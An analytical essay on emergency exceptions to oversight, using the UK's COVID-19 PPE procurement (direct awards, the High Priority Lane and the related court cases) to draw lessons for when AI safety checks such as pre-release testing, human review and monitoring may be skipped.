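# Emergency exceptions to oversight: the COVID procurement record and its lessons for AI safety checks

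## What an emergency exception is and which checks it sets aside

An emergency exception is a rule or practice that lets someone skip a normally required check because the matter is urgent. Governments have written such exceptions into the law on public purchasing, medical devices and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Companies and public bodies write them into their own policies, or act as though they had. The COVID-19 pandemic severely tested the purchasing exceptions. The UK alone spent about £14.9 billion on personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks, gowns and gloves, and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

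In the spring of 2020, British hospitals were running short of personal protective equipment (PPE). On 19 March, government analysts calculated that England would run out of aprons and some types of mask in less than two weeks. By April, the Scottish health service's central store held less than a day's worth of long-sleeved gowns. Prices were rising "daily, if not hourly", according to *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the procurement volume of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. Andy Wood, who led one of the government's buying teams, recalled being told on his first day to "buy as much PPE as we possibly could because people were dying".

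Under the ordinary rules, a public body had to advertise any sizeable contract and wait for suppliers to bid. Sanchez-Graells (2025), in *Public Procurement During Emergencies*, an expert report for the same inquiry, puts the minimum at 40 days for a one-stage competition and 65 days for a two-stage one, in which the buyer first narrows the field. These minimums exclude the time the buyer spends writing the specifications before the launch, and in practice competitions run longer, with an average of 96 days in the EU single market in 2021. The law allowed an accelerated version for urgent cases, with minimums of 25 and 35 days, but officials generally stopped treating a PPE offer as credible once it was two weeks old. Even an accelerated competition would have taken longer than the stock or the offers lasted. That left the direct award, in which a public body gives a contract to a supplier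 without any competition.

### The six parts of an exception

An emergency exception has six parts, whether or not anybody wrote them down:

- The trigger is the condition that must hold, and the person who must declare it, before anyone may use the exception.
- The scope is the check that falls away, and the goods, systems or cases for which it does so.
- The substitute check is the lighter or faster check that takes its place.
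- The record is what the person using the exception must write down, and who gets to see it.
- The end is the date or event that brings the ordinary check back. The firmest kind is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it.
- The later review is an examination of whether the use was justified, ideally by someone who had no hand in it.

Two British exceptions from 2020 show how much the parts of an exception can differ. Hallett describes the exceptional use authorisation, which let hospitals use a medical device, such as a ventilator, without the CE mark that shows compliance with EU safety rules. Sanchez-Graells describes the direct award.

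| Part | Medical device without a CE mark | Contract without competition |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The regulator accepts that there is an immediate clinical need and no alternative | The buyer itself judges that an unforeseeable event has made the need extremely urgent |
| Scope | The usual safety assessment, for that device | Competition, as far as strictly necessary |
| Substitute check | A risk assessment | No substitute, though the duty to look for conflicts of interest remains |
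| Record | Monthly reports to the regulator on how many devices went out, and to whom | A written justification and a public notice of the award |
| End | The permission is temporary | No date, but each contract should cover only the short-term need |
| Later review | The regulator receives reports of adverse incidents | Ordinary oversight and court challenge |

The left-hand column describes a fairly complete exception, while the right-hand one has a demanding trigger but very little else. Sanchez-Graells calls emergency purchasing of this kind authorised but unregulated, because the law sets out when a buyer may skip the competition and leaves what happens next to the buyer's discretion.

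He traces the gap to an assumption that emergencies are small and rare. For example, when a storm damages a school wall, the authority hires a builder it already knows, and the one unusual contract is easy to spot and examine. That assumption was roughly right for a long time. His search of a UK contracts database found four award notices that cited extreme urgency for the years 2015 to 2018, and 272 for the pandemic. He warns that the data are poor, but the increase is hardly in doubt. Once the exception becomes the normal way to buy, an improper award no longer stands out, which makes it much harder for ordinary oversight to catch.

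### What the purchasing checks are for

Purchasing rules guard against corruption, which involves dishonesty, and maladministration, which can result from carelessness or bad judgement alone. Sanchez-Graells argues that in an emergency the first aim stays the same but the second shrinks, so the buyer tries to lose as little public money as possible instead of getting the best value for it. Each of the ordinary checks addresses a different part of these two risks.

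Competition makes suppliers bid against one another on price, quality and speed of delivery, and it limits an official's freedom to pick a favourite. The waiting time gives companies that do not already know the buyer the weeks they need to prepare a bid, so an unduly short deadline can be a sign of corruption.

Supplier vetting, or due diligence, checks whether a company is solvent, honest and capable of delivering, which a competition cannot establish. The work is slow and requires skilled people. In the first weeks of the British PPE operation, one or two officials did the initial vetting of UK companies, at about 20 checks a day. The operation went on to receive offers from some 15,000 suppliers. At the starting rate, vetting all of them would have taken about two years, with checks done seven days a week.

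A conflict-of-interest declaration reveals whether anyone with a say in a decision stands to gain from it. It takes almost no time, since it is a question on a form, but the question has to cover everyone involved in the decision. The Department of Health and Social Care asked new suppliers about their ties to the department and its associated bodies. By then officials from several other departments had joined the buying teams, so a supplier with a friend among them could truthfully declare nothing. Hallett concludes that the department's definition was too narrow.

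Technical inspection protects the person who will wear the mask. An FFP3 mask, the type hospitals needed for the riskiest procedures, must filter out 99% of particles, and a nurse cannot judge that by looking. Safety certificates were not reliable proof either, because some suppliers forged them, a few in the name of testing bodies that did not exist. The forgeries convinced untrained buyers, and experts sometimes had to compare the goods with the certificate to detect them.

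Spending approval requires the agreement of somebody who is not desperate for the goods. In the UK this is usually the Treasury, the finance ministry, which asked buyers to make reasonable attempts to pay no more than 25% above the recent average price. Of all the checks, it is perhaps the one that most easily becomes a formality. In March 2020 the office of Stephen Barclay, the minister responsible for public spending, expressed "deep discomfort" about how little anyone seemed to have done to make sure a $20 million batch of PPE was safe. It approved the purchase anyway after hearing that two weeks of stock remained.

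The last check is publication. British public bodies had to publish a notice of each contract within 30 days of awarding it, so that rivals, journalists and auditors could see who had got the money. Sanchez-Graells points out that breaches of all the other rules are hard to detect without these notices. Compiling them took a lot of manual work in 2020, which left people less time for buying. But a notice published after a contract is signed does not delay any delivery. Urgency is therefore a strong argument against a 40-day competition but a weak one against publication, and anyone who invokes an emergency to drop both should have to justify each separately.

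### The corresponding checks on AI systems

Four checks on AI systems matter most here. One is testing before release, which most resembles technical inspection. The developer or an outside evaluator gives a model tasks to find out whether it can do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon, and whether it behaves as its makers intend. The tests come before release so that only a few people have access to the model until the results are known.

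The second check is the conformity assessment, a legal procedure in which providers show that a system meets the law's requirements before it is sold or used. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires it for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who is creditworthy. The term is older than AI law. Ventilator manufacturers also go through a conformity assessment, which the exceptional use authorisation described above lets them bypass.

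In human review, a person with the authority to disagree looks at each decision the system proposes, such as a refused benefit, a diagnosis or a military target, before it takes effect. The reviewer is there to catch individual errors, because a system that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about a particular case. Review adds time to every decision, so it is an obvious candidate for suspension when decisions pile up.

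Monitoring in use covers logs, complaints and incident reports after the system has gone live. It can reveal problems that testers did not think to look for. Like publication, it does not delay deployment. It is also how people would find out that skipping an earlier check had been a mistake.

There is less room to delay an AI check than a mask inspection. A buyer who skips inspecting masks before purchase can still hold them in a warehouse and have them inspected before anyone wears one. An AI system that goes straight into use affects people from the first hour, and if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall it.

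### Two meanings of "break-glass"

"Break-glass" means skipping a check in order to act, on condition that the use is logged and reviewed. The term comes from fire alarms behind a small pane of glass, which anyone can break in a second and everyone can later see was broken. Hospital record systems have borrowed the idea. A doctor treating an unconscious patient can open a restricted file at once, but the system logs the access and someone later asks the doctor to account for it.

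People also use "break-glass" for an emergency stop, a control that shuts a system down before it does harm. Stopping a system needlessly interrupts its service for a while, whereas skipping a check needlessly lets through what the check was meant to catch. An emergency stop should therefore be easy to use even on thin evidence, but the same leniency should not apply to skipping checks. Here, the term refers only to skipping checks in an emergency.

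Not every emergency exception is a break-glass one. A waiver is a named official's decision that a requirement need not be met in a particular case, so someone must approve it first. The exceptional use authorisation is close to a waiver, because the regulator must agree. The direct award is closer to break-glass, because the buyer decides alone, acts, and explains in writing. In 2020 there was no assurance that anyone would read the explanation.

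### Why have exceptions at all

The simplest argument for an emergency exception is that delay can also harm people. A check prevents bad purchases, but nothing can be bought until it is finished. For most contracts the delay hardly matters, since an office can go a month without new printers. In the spring of 2020 it mattered a great deal. A member of the Royal College of Nursing described colleagues making protective clothing out of bin bags.

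The other argument for a formal exception is that it at least creates a place to record why a rule was set aside. Without one, people who cannot get what they need through the official route find another, and the rule is broken without a record. Amanda Sullivan, a health service chief executive in Nottinghamshire, told the inquiry that senior staff ordered gowns on Amazon with their own credit cards and claimed the money back. This is one account, and it does not show that anybody broke a rule. But an expense claim records little beyond the price, so an auditor could not learn from it why the buyer trusted the seller or whether anyone checked the gowns.

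Emergency exceptions are awkward to apply when the urgency is the buyer's own fault. Government advisers recommended adding 20 million gowns to the UK's pandemic stockpile in June 2019, but the purchase did not begin until February 2020. UK law does not allow a direct award when the buyer caused the urgency or could have foreseen the need. According to Sanchez-Graells, a body that has planned badly must then choose between breaching the rules and delaying its response to an extremely urgent need. A strict trigger gives officials a reason to prepare, but those who have not prepared may be tempted to break the law, while a loose trigger lets officials neglect preparation with little consequence. No wording of the trigger removes this problem, which is one reason the record and the later review matter so much.

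A good objection to emergency exceptions is that a faster check will often do. When the government asked industry for new ventilators, the medical devices regulator joined the projects early and tested designs while engineers were still changing them. Ministers, including the prime minister, encouraged officials to facilitate a purchase from Dyson, the appliance maker, but reviewers found its ventilator less clinically viable than others, and Dyson got no contract. For masks, the workplace safety regulator took over the assessment of some products, and the average approval time fell from about 12 weeks to about two at the start of the pandemic. Although manufacturers lost track of which regulator was in charge and some suppliers abused the scheme, it still provided a check.

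Paul Deighton, who led the government's PPE purchasing from April 2020, told the inquiry, "We still needed deliberate but we didn't need slow." That seems right, and it means that skipping a check is justified only when even a quicker version would take too long. The quicker version has to be prepared before the emergency. In early 2020 British regulators had no pandemic plan, no list of approved products and no agreed minimum specifications for equipment against a disease like COVID-19, and they had to write the specifications while hospitals waited.

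## Who could declare urgency and on what legal test

In 2020 a British ministry, council or hospital could make a direct award without an outside body declaring an emergency. The health department awarded all of its roughly 400 PPE contracts directly. Across UK public bodies, direct awards rose from an estimated 7% of contract awards in 2019 to 13% in 2020.

The legal basis was regulation 32(2)(c) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which allowed buyers to use the negotiated procedure without prior publication. Its wording follows Article 32 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) almost exactly, and EU purchasing law bound the UK until the end of 2020. A buyer had to meet all five conditions of the test. In *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, a case about a government contract for focus groups, the High Court judge O'Farrell (2021) held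 that the buyer bears the burden of proof and that courts must read the exception strictly.

### The five conditions

Being in a hurry does not amount to extreme urgency and justifies only an accelerated competition. The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of the UK government, told buyers in its pandemic guidance that they had to be reacting to a genuine emergency, not planning for one.

The buyer must also be unable to meet the time limits for a competition, even an accelerated one. The courts let the buyer count the time needed to prepare the competition and mark bids, as well as the legal minimum. Simon Soothill of the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing agency, gave evidence that competitions among registered market-research firms normally took six to eight weeks, or two weeks at the quickest if every document was ready at the start.

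The events behind the urgency must have been unforeseeable by that particular buyer. *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (Burnett, Coulson and Carr, 2022), the appeal judgment in the focus-group case, describes a Scottish dispute over de-icing salt that illustrates this test. The Scottish court accepted a direct award for one hard winter but rejected the same justification for the next, because the authority had failed to heed the warnings of the first. The lawyers in the appeal cited no other earlier British case on the test, so buyers in 2020 had little British case law to guide them.

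The buyer must also not have caused the urgency. In the salt case this condition led to the same answer, since an authority that ignores a warning has helped to cause its own shortage. With PPE, a hospital that ran out of gowns because the national stockpile failed could fairly say that the shortage was not its fault. The central government could say so less easily, since it had set up the stockpile and, as Hallett found, was "wholly unprepared" to expand its emergency buying. The claimants in the focus-group case did not press this point, so the judges did not have to decide how badly a buyer must plan before it loses the exception.

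Finally, the direct award must be strictly necessary, which limits what the buyer orders and for how long. The European Commission advised that such contracts should cover the gap until the buyer could arrange something more stable. It also advised that buyers could go straight to one chosen supplier only if no other could deliver in time. The British courts were less strict about this than the Commission.

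### When the test stopped being met

Regulation 32 does not require anyone outside the buying body to agree that the conditions hold, and it sets no date after which buyers must stop relying on urgency. Some other grounds in the same regulation have safeguards that the urgency ground lacks. A buyer that skips a competition because an earlier one drew no suitable bids must send a report to the authorities if they ask for it, and repeat orders from an existing supplier may not normally run for more than three years.

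The legal test instead uses the word "unforeseeable", which should make the exception harder to use as a crisis goes on. In July 2020, *Extreme urgency?*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warned clients that a pandemic arguably stops being unforeseeable after some months, even if people are still feeling its effects. Officials at the Crown Commercial Service had made a similar point on 21 April, when they asked colleagues to justify the focus-group contract and wrote, "Covid is no longer unforeseen unfortunately".

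The test applies to each contract at the time of the decision, so there is no single date when it stopped being met, and neither court in the focus-group case gave one. A rough estimate is possible for needs that officials could already see in late March, such as a summer's supply of masks. A competition started then would have finished by late May on Soothill's figures, or around the end of June at the EU average of 96 days. The case for a direct award to meet foreseeable, continuing needs was therefore weak by early summer, though a fresh shock, such as the sudden loss of a supplier, could still have justified one later.

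The main objection to this estimate is that the people who would have run the competitions were already exhausted. Catherine Hunt, an official on the government's communications team, worked 51 days without a break in March and April. This is a serious practical objection, but it applies less to each later month, and it is also a reason to bring in more buyers. Hunt's team ran a competition for similar research that July, which took just over two months.

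### The Public First case

The focus-group contract went to Public First, an opinion research company. On 27 February 2020 the government wanted its coronavirus messages tested by the following afternoon. Public First already had focus groups booked in Crawley that evening for another government job, so officials switched the topic. The next day Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser and a friend of the company's founders, strongly recommended that the government keep using Public First. Alex Aiken, the head of government communications, agreed. The company later tested the slogan "Stay at home, protect the NHS, save lives".

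The government sent the contract letter on 5 June, with effect from 3 March, after it had already paid the company about £348,000. This is retrospective approval, meaning permission sought after the money is spent. The delay also affected the legal test, because the judges assessed the urgency as it stood in the spring, when the work began and officials drafted the terms, rather than in June.

The first draft of the contract would have allowed up to nine months and £2.5 million. An official at the Crown Commercial Service replied that this was a lot of money, that any need beyond 12 weeks should go out to tender, and that a new tender was "not a difficult thing". The two sides settled by email on six months and a ceiling of £840,000, which limited the contract more than two rounds of litigation did. The government eventually paid about £564,000.

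The Good Law Project, a not-for-profit company that campaigns through the courts, sued in July 2020. It argued that the direct award was not strictly necessary, that six months was too long, and that the choice of Public First gave an appearance of bias. O'Farrell rejected the first two arguments. She held that the government had needed the research at once and that nobody could have known in March and April how long the crisis would last.

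The judge found for the claimants on apparent bias and declared the award unlawful. The legal question was whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that Cummings was biased; nobody alleged that he actually was. She held that friendship alone did not meet that standard in such a small industry, but that it did oblige officials to show they had chosen fairly. They had considered no other agency, written down no criteria, and not used the filter for drawing up a shortlist from a government database of more than 300 research suppliers. She also rejected the argument that there was no time to brief another agency, because officials had briefed Public First by telephone, using another firm's discussion guide.

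Burnett and the other appeal judges reversed that finding in January 2022. They reasoned that if the emergency had freed the minister from holding a competition, a fair-minded observer would not expect a comparison of suppliers either. Requiring one would create a "procurement regime-light" that Parliament had never enacted. They also thought the judge had been wrong to set aside unchallenged evidence from Aiken and Hunt, who had explained that only two companies could do the work and that the one not chosen was already doing it. Officials did not need to have recorded their reasons at the time. The judges doubted whether the rules on apparent bias apply to a direct award, but assumed for the appeal that they do.

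The reasoning about competition is hard to fault, but the reasoning about records is less convincing, at least as a guide to good practice. Officials could have written a few lines in ten minutes explaining why they chose Public First over another supplier, and the urgency of the research does not explain why nobody did. If officials can give their reasons in a witness statement months later, they have less incentive to record them when they make the decision.

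### How much the courts control urgency

In principle a court decides for itself whether the urgency was real, but the buyer controls most of what goes into that decision, starting with the definition of the need. Both courts accepted that the government was entitled to want more focus groups immediately, and from a second company. If a buyer defines its need as immediate, no competition can be fast enough to meet it. The appeal judges also rejected the argument that a buyer must first turn to suppliers it already has a contract with.

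Burnett and colleagues also thought that objecting to the contract's six-month term relied on hindsight, and that the term mattered less because the government paid only for the work it ordered. They said that even an accelerated competition for such a contract would take months, a generous reading of evidence that included Soothill's two-week minimum. In July 2020 the government used the contract for research on leaving the EU and on attitudes to the union between the UK's nations, which had little to do with the virus. The courts treated this as a question of how the government had used the contract, which did not make the original award unlawful.

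Unlike an ordinary competition, a direct award also leaves no losing bidders with a reason to sue, and no rival of Public First ever objected. O'Farrell allowed the Good Law Project to bring the claim partly for that reason. The government did not appeal on the point, but the appeal judges said that the right of complete outsiders to bring such claims was "ripe for review".

Urgency excuses a buyer from competition, but other duties can still apply. Mondaq's *Courts consider legality of procurement decisions taken during the pandemic* records that, in another 2022 case, the High Court found that the High Priority Lane for PPE offers breached the duty of equal treatment. The Good Law Project had also tried to add an equal-treatment argument to its challenge to the Public First contract, but O'Farrell refused because it asked too late.

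### The Procurement Act 2023

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 February 2025. Sanchez-Graells notes that Scotland kept the old rules. The Act retains an urgency ground much like the previous one. The buyer still decides, and the goods must be strictly necessary for reasons of "extreme and unavoidable urgency". Under the Act's part on the *Award of public contracts and procedures*, the buyer must publish a notice before making the award and consider whether there are grounds for excluding the supplier. It may use an otherwise barred supplier if nobody else can deliver in time.

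The larger change is section 42, which lets a minister make regulations permitting direct awards when necessary to protect life or health, or public order or safety. The government's *Explanatory Notes to the Procurement Act 2023* (2023) give the COVID-19 pandemic as the model and state that the power, unlike the urgency ground, covers foreseeable emergencies. The minister can name particular contracts or whole classes of them. Buyers may then award those contracts directly without having to prove that the need was unforeseeable or that a competition would have taken too long.

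This helps buyers who have planned badly, but it also removes the penalty for bad planning. Nothing in section 42 stops a minister from using it for a shortage that the minister's own department caused. But the minister now has to declare the emergency publicly and answer to Parliament for it. The government expects to use the power rarely, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a nutshell*.

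Under section 122 of the *Procurement Act 2023* (2023), the regulations take effect as soon as the minister makes them, but lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. The 28 days exclude any period when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when either House is adjourned for more than four days, so regulations made just before a summer recess could run for much longer without a vote. In a market like that of April 2020, a government could spend billions before the first vote. If the regulations lapse, contracts already signed remain valid, and the minister can make new regulations.

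Once both Houses have approved the regulations, the Act sets no date on which they expire. The minister must keep them under review and revoke them on concluding that direct awards are no longer necessary, so the minister who declared the emergency also decides when it is over, unless the regulations include an end date. The Act allows a minister to include one but does not require it, and Parliament could press for one.

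## How a priority channel favoured suppliers with political connections

Competitions help buyers choose between suppliers as well as find a good price. When the health department stopped holding them for PPE, it had thousands of offers and no agreed way to sort them. The High Priority Lane emerged as a result. From March to May 2020, it handled offers passed on by ministers, MPs and senior officials, along with some others that looked promising. According to Hallett, 117 of the department's 374 PPE contracts came through the lane. They were worth £4.2 billion, or 49% of the department's PPE spending.

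### How the lane arose

In March 2020, companies with masks to sell, or with a contact who had some, began writing to ministers and MPs. Some wanted a profit and others wanted to help. Large companies used to dealing with ministers were reluctant to fill in a web form, and officials thought it unrealistic to insist. The politicians forwarded the offers, heard nothing, and asked what had happened. The Cabinet Office (2025), in its closing statement to the inquiry, describes one offer that never led to a contract but kept five officials and the office of the government's chief commercial officer busy answering queries.

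On 22 March Emily Lawson, a health service executive helping to set up the buying operation, asked a consultant to handle promising leads from ministers and industry. She wanted to pick out the offers most likely to lead to deliveries and to shield her colleagues from senior people chasing progress. The referred offers got their own mailbox and a small team.

The government then received more offers than officials could read. On 23 March, officials had warned against a public appeal for PPE without a system for sorting the replies. About 3,000 offers arrived in the first week after the online portal opened on 30 March, and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, still made the public appeal on 10 April. On one day in May, officials were assessing 6,063 offers, another 2,400 were waiting, and three were moving towards a contract.

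Max Cairnduff, a former commercial lawyer, took over the lane on 1 April and dropped "VIP" from its name because he thought it gave the wrong impression. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he had expected his team to be like sewage workers, clearing noise out of the system, and was surprised by how good some of the offers were.

For a few days officials considered sending every large offer of scarce goods to the lane, whoever had referred it. By 6 April they had decided that the team was too small, so large, reliable offers from the portal would stay in the general queue with a priority tag, though some reached the lane anyway. By mid-April officials were also moving a supplier's case into the lane if the supplier complained to a senior figure about its treatment on the general route.

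### What a referral gained a supplier

Suppliers using the portal filled in a questionnaire and waited for a caseworker to contact them if their offer looked credible. Referrals came in by email, and the priority lane's team aimed to contact those suppliers within 24 hours. The team was instructed to apply less demanding criteria at this first sorting. Most offers arrived incomplete, so a caseworker who answered questions and explained what was missing could turn a weak offer into an acceptable one. Early contact also helped because offers went stale quickly.

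After the first sorting, offers in the priority lane went through the same product and supplier checks as other offers. In April Cairnduff asked the technical assurance team, which compared products with the required specifications, to give some weight to a VIP case when two were otherwise equal. Its head, David Moore, refused, writing, "I do not worry about hurting a VIP feelings". Cairnduff now says Moore was right. But the lane had already influenced which offers reached Moore's team.

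The lane was not always fast. In the first half of April it had four core caseworkers, while the general route had 55, and by the end of the month Cairnduff called it "swamped". Even so, it was generously staffed for its workload. At its height it had 38 of the buying operation's 508 officials, or 7%, to handle less than 3% of the suppliers.

The case of Meller Designs, a fashion company, shows how a personal connection could help. Its owner, David Meller, was a friend of Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, and had given £3,250 to Gove's campaign for the Conservative leadership in 2016. On 19 March Meller emailed Gove's office to offer PPE, and he later wrote again. The office forwarded both emails to officials, who did not reply to either. On 26 March he spoke to Gove and Theodore Agnew, another minister, and Gove asked his team to make sure officials were following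 up the offers.

Officials' documents then described the offer as "high profile" and noted that Meller had "Michael Gove's ear". The company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove did no checks on the company and told the inquiry that he had no influence on the awards. Hallett does not find otherwise, but she asks why officials would record a supplier's connections if they made no difference. Many suppliers who did not have a minister's phone number must also have written twice and received no reply.

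### The figures

The table combines Hallett's data with a comparison of held-back stock that the inquiry's lawyers put to witnesses, as the Cabinet Office reports it.

| Measure | In the lane | Outside it | Main weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that won a contract | 54 of 430 (12.6%) | 160 of 15,194 (1.1%) | Many suppliers outside the lane had nothing usable to offer |
| Contracts placed directly with manufacturers | 13 of 117 (11%) | 73 of 257 (28%) | Information missing for 9% of lane contracts and 23% of others |
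| Contracts with some stock held back on arrival | 55% | 38% | Includes usable goods in an inconvenient format |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality failure | 21 of 117 (18%) | 19 of 257 (7%) | No adjustment for the size of the contract |
| Average unit price | Higher for each type of PPE | Lower | Covers 262 contracts, with no adjustment for date, specification or freight |

Hallett says that lane suppliers were about 13 times more likely to win a contract, a figure obtained by dividing the rounded rates of 13% and 1%. The underlying counts give about 12. The Cabinet Office's success rate of 11.86% implies 51 winning companies, but Smyth (2025), a health minister correcting the record in Parliament, put the total at 52 after officials found one they had missed. These differences are small, but counting offers instead of suppliers lowers the ratio to about four. By that measure, 6% of lane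 offers led to orders, compared with 1.4% of other offers.

### Testing the officials' defence

The officials who ran the buying say the lane did better because its offers were better. Chris Hall, a manager, told the inquiry that "the advantage accrues from the nature of the offers in the queue". Andy Wood, another manager, who could see all the routes, recalled credible offers from companies such as Amazon, Unilever and Bunzl, a large distributor. On the general route, many suppliers gave too little information, did not answer repeated calls, or offered goods that nobody wanted.

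Differences in how serious the suppliers were could in principle explain the whole gap in success rates. If the lane gave no advantage and every supplier in it was serious, then at the lane's success rate the 160 winners outside it would have come from about 1,270 equally serious suppliers. The other 92% of the general queue would never have been in contention. That is conceivable, because when the government appealed for ventilators, officials thought only 40 of the first 700 or so offers worth following up. So the 12-to-1 ratio does not prove favouritism. The guidance, the emails and officials' own accounts of how they treated the two groups are better evidence of it.

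The people running the lane also had little basis at the time for believing that its offers were better than those from other routes. Cairnduff said that in April 2020 he could not see what was happening on the other routes. Nearly two-thirds of the referrers whose evidence the inquiry analysed had not checked the supplier they recommended.

The lane's contracts appear to have gone worse than the others, with more than twice the rate of confirmed quality failures. But they were also about twice as large, averaging £36 million against £17 million, and a bigger order gives more chances for something to go wrong. Per £1 billion spent, the lane had about five failed contracts and the other routes just over four. That difference is much smaller, and it is hard to say more without the value of the failed contracts. Neither comparison is evidence that the lane's goods were better, though its contracts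 should have gone at least as well as the others if it had mainly attracted better suppliers.

Missing data cannot explain why the lane bought less often from manufacturers. Even if every lane contract with missing information had gone to a manufacturer, and no such contract outside the lane had, the lane's share would be only about 20%, still below the 28% outside it. The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. The contracts outside the lane include those of two teams whose job was to buy as directly as possible from manufacturers, one in China and one working with British manufacturers. It would be fairer to compare the lane with the general portal alone, but Hallett's figures do not separate the portal's contracts from those of the two teams.

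The evidence on price conflicts. Hallett found higher average prices in the priority lane, but the government's internal auditors compared three buying routes across ten categories of PPE and found the lane cheapest in three, most expensive in three and in the middle for four. Hallett acknowledges that the government tended to accept lane offers earlier, when prices were high, and that middlemen would also have raised the price. The department believed it had to pay more to get anything at all. These figures do not justify concluding that political connections led the government to overpay.

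The officials also argue that the lane protected everyone else from interruption. This has some merit, since people really were chasing officials and someone had to deal with them. But the lane took experienced buyers away from the general queue, and an internal update in April recorded that "VIP escalation is obstructing progress of more viable opportunities". Letting complainants into the lane must also have encouraged more complaints.

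Gove defended chasing up offers as democratic accountability, and Cairnduff gave an example that supports him. A Korean supplier with a credible-looking offer could get no answer and went to a Labour peer, who asked a health minister whether the team had mishandled the offer or the whole system was failing. It was proper for a minister to pass that question on. However, answering it requires checking how long offers are waiting across the queue, and does not require moving the Korean offer to the front.

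### The High Court ruling of January 2022

The Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, a doctors' campaign group, challenged nine direct awards to three companies, PestFix, Clandeboye and Ayanda. Monckton Chambers' *Judgment* (2022) puts the awards' combined value at more than £700 million. The health department argued that extreme urgency displaced or at least weakened its duty to treat suppliers equally. O'Farrell disagreed in *Good Law Project v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2022).

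She reasoned that the urgency rule removes the competition but leaves the general principles of purchasing law in place. If several suppliers could meet the need, she wrote, "dispensing with a competition does not justify arbitrary or unfair selection criteria" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer). Where only one supplier could, the duty to select fairly does not apply, because there is nobody to compare it with. Sanchez-Graells's *Interesting twist on the interpretation of extremely urgent procurement rules* highlights this limit. PPE had many possible suppliers, so the department had acted unlawfully in giving PestFix and Ayanda preference simply because their offers were in the lane.

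O'Farrell did not grant the claimants the formal declaration they had sought that the awards were unlawful. In judicial review, English courts must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. She found that both companies' offers deserved priority on their merits and would very likely have won contracts anyway. As the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports, she added that the contracts had been performed or had expired, and that it was "sufficient that the illegality is marked by this judgment". She dismissed the challenge to Clandeboye's contracts and rejected most of the claimants' other arguments, which concerned inadequate reasons and irrational decisions.

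The Good Law Project points out that, by value, the overwhelming majority of what PestFix and Ayanda supplied could not be used in the NHS. This can be reconciled with the finding on merit, since an offer of a large quantity of a scarce product can look strong and still lead to unusable goods. But the test for a remedy covers only the companies that won. It leaves out any supplier in the general queue whose offer lapsed before anyone called, and no such supplier was in court.

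The law is not fully settled. In the Public First appeal, decided the same month, the judges held that a buyer entitled to skip a competition did not have to compare suppliers in some other way. The Cabinet Office notes that Sanchez-Graells sees some contradiction between the two cases, and that no court has considered the lane since. The cases could be reconciled if a buyer in an emergency need not compare suppliers but must use criteria relevant to the purchase if it does.

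### Favourable treatment, but no evidence of corrupt awards

Hallett concludes that officials gave some suppliers favourable treatment and that the lane was "inherently biased towards those with connections to the UK government", though not by design. She finds no evidence of cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award contracts. Officials, not ministers, took those decisions, and they relied on the checks that followed the first sorting.

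The party connections are suggestive but hard to interpret. Of 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 had a link to the Conservative Party, and the other 21 had no link to any party. But the Conservatives were in government, so the ministers whom suppliers wrote to and the special advisers who knew about the lane early had ties to the party. In the Cabinet Office's analysis of about 420 lane cases, over 70% of those with a known referrer came from officials, from Hancock's office, or from four members of the House of Lords with a role in PPE buying.

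Labour politicians could use the lane too. Rachel Reeves, then a Labour spokeswoman, referred about 20 suppliers, and officials rejected them all. That proves little, because at the lane's average success rate, all 20 would be rejected about one time in 15.

Transparency International UK (2026), an anti-corruption group, responded that the inquiry had confirmed its own finding of "systemic bias in awarding contracts" to people connected with the governing party. That goes further than Hallett, who places the bias in the early handling of offers. Her figure about missing checks concerns the referrers, and officials still vetted the suppliers later. Stricter rules for the person who signs the contract would have done little about a preference that operated weeks earlier, when officials decided which suppliers to call back.

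### Why status filled the gap

The priority channel could favour suppliers with political connections without anyone being corrupt. Officials needed to rank offers in minutes, and proper vetting took far longer. The referrer's name was at the top of the email and took no effort to read, and a referrer whom officials ignored was likely to complain. When buyers remove an objective filter without replacing it, they often judge by status because that is easiest.

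Officials also treated status as evidence that a supplier was credible, though it doesn't show whether a factory has masks. Andrew Feldman, a Conservative peer who volunteered to find suppliers, sometimes mentioned their links to the party. Hall took this to mean Feldman had some confidence in them. One of Ayanda's advisers had previously sat on a government trade board, and the official in charge of finding new suppliers said this made him seem trustworthy.

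A recommendation can still be useful. Cairnduff thought Feldman's referrals improved because Feldman asked which of his earlier ones had worked out. The referrals were useful because of this record of past results, which officials could have kept for every referrer regardless of rank.

The separate programme that bought COVID-19 tests also had a priority mailbox, which took offers linked to politicians or senior officials along with other promising ones. Of these offers, 16% led to contracts, compared with 5.4% to 7.3% elsewhere. The health agency's review found that all offers had faced the same scientific evaluation. As with the lane, some of the gap may reflect better offers, but no witness could explain why a politician's involvement should make a test more credible.

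Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such lane, and Sanchez-Graells could not find one in any other country. Northern Ireland put every offer through the same process and reported no trouble with the volume, but it has fewer than 2 million people, so its experience may not apply to England. Wales is a more useful comparison because its officials were overwhelmed, with delays of up to ten days in sorting offers, yet did not create a separate channel for well-connected suppliers.

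The department had better criteria available. O'Farrell describes a daily 8.30am call that settled which products were most urgent and what minimum quantities were worth pursuing. Officials could have first filtered every offer by urgency and quantity, then ranked those that passed by delivery date. The priority tag on the general route was a step in that direction, and it didn't require a referrer.

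Hallett recommends having no high priority lane in future and judging all offers by the same objective criteria. Suppliers who approach a minister would get a standard reply directing them to the portal and asking them not to chase officials. That will work only if someone responds to offers made through the portal. Meller wrote twice before he spoke to Gove, and if the queue is as slow in the next emergency, suppliers who can contact a minister directly will do so.

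## Antibody tests and hospital prediction models used before they were validated

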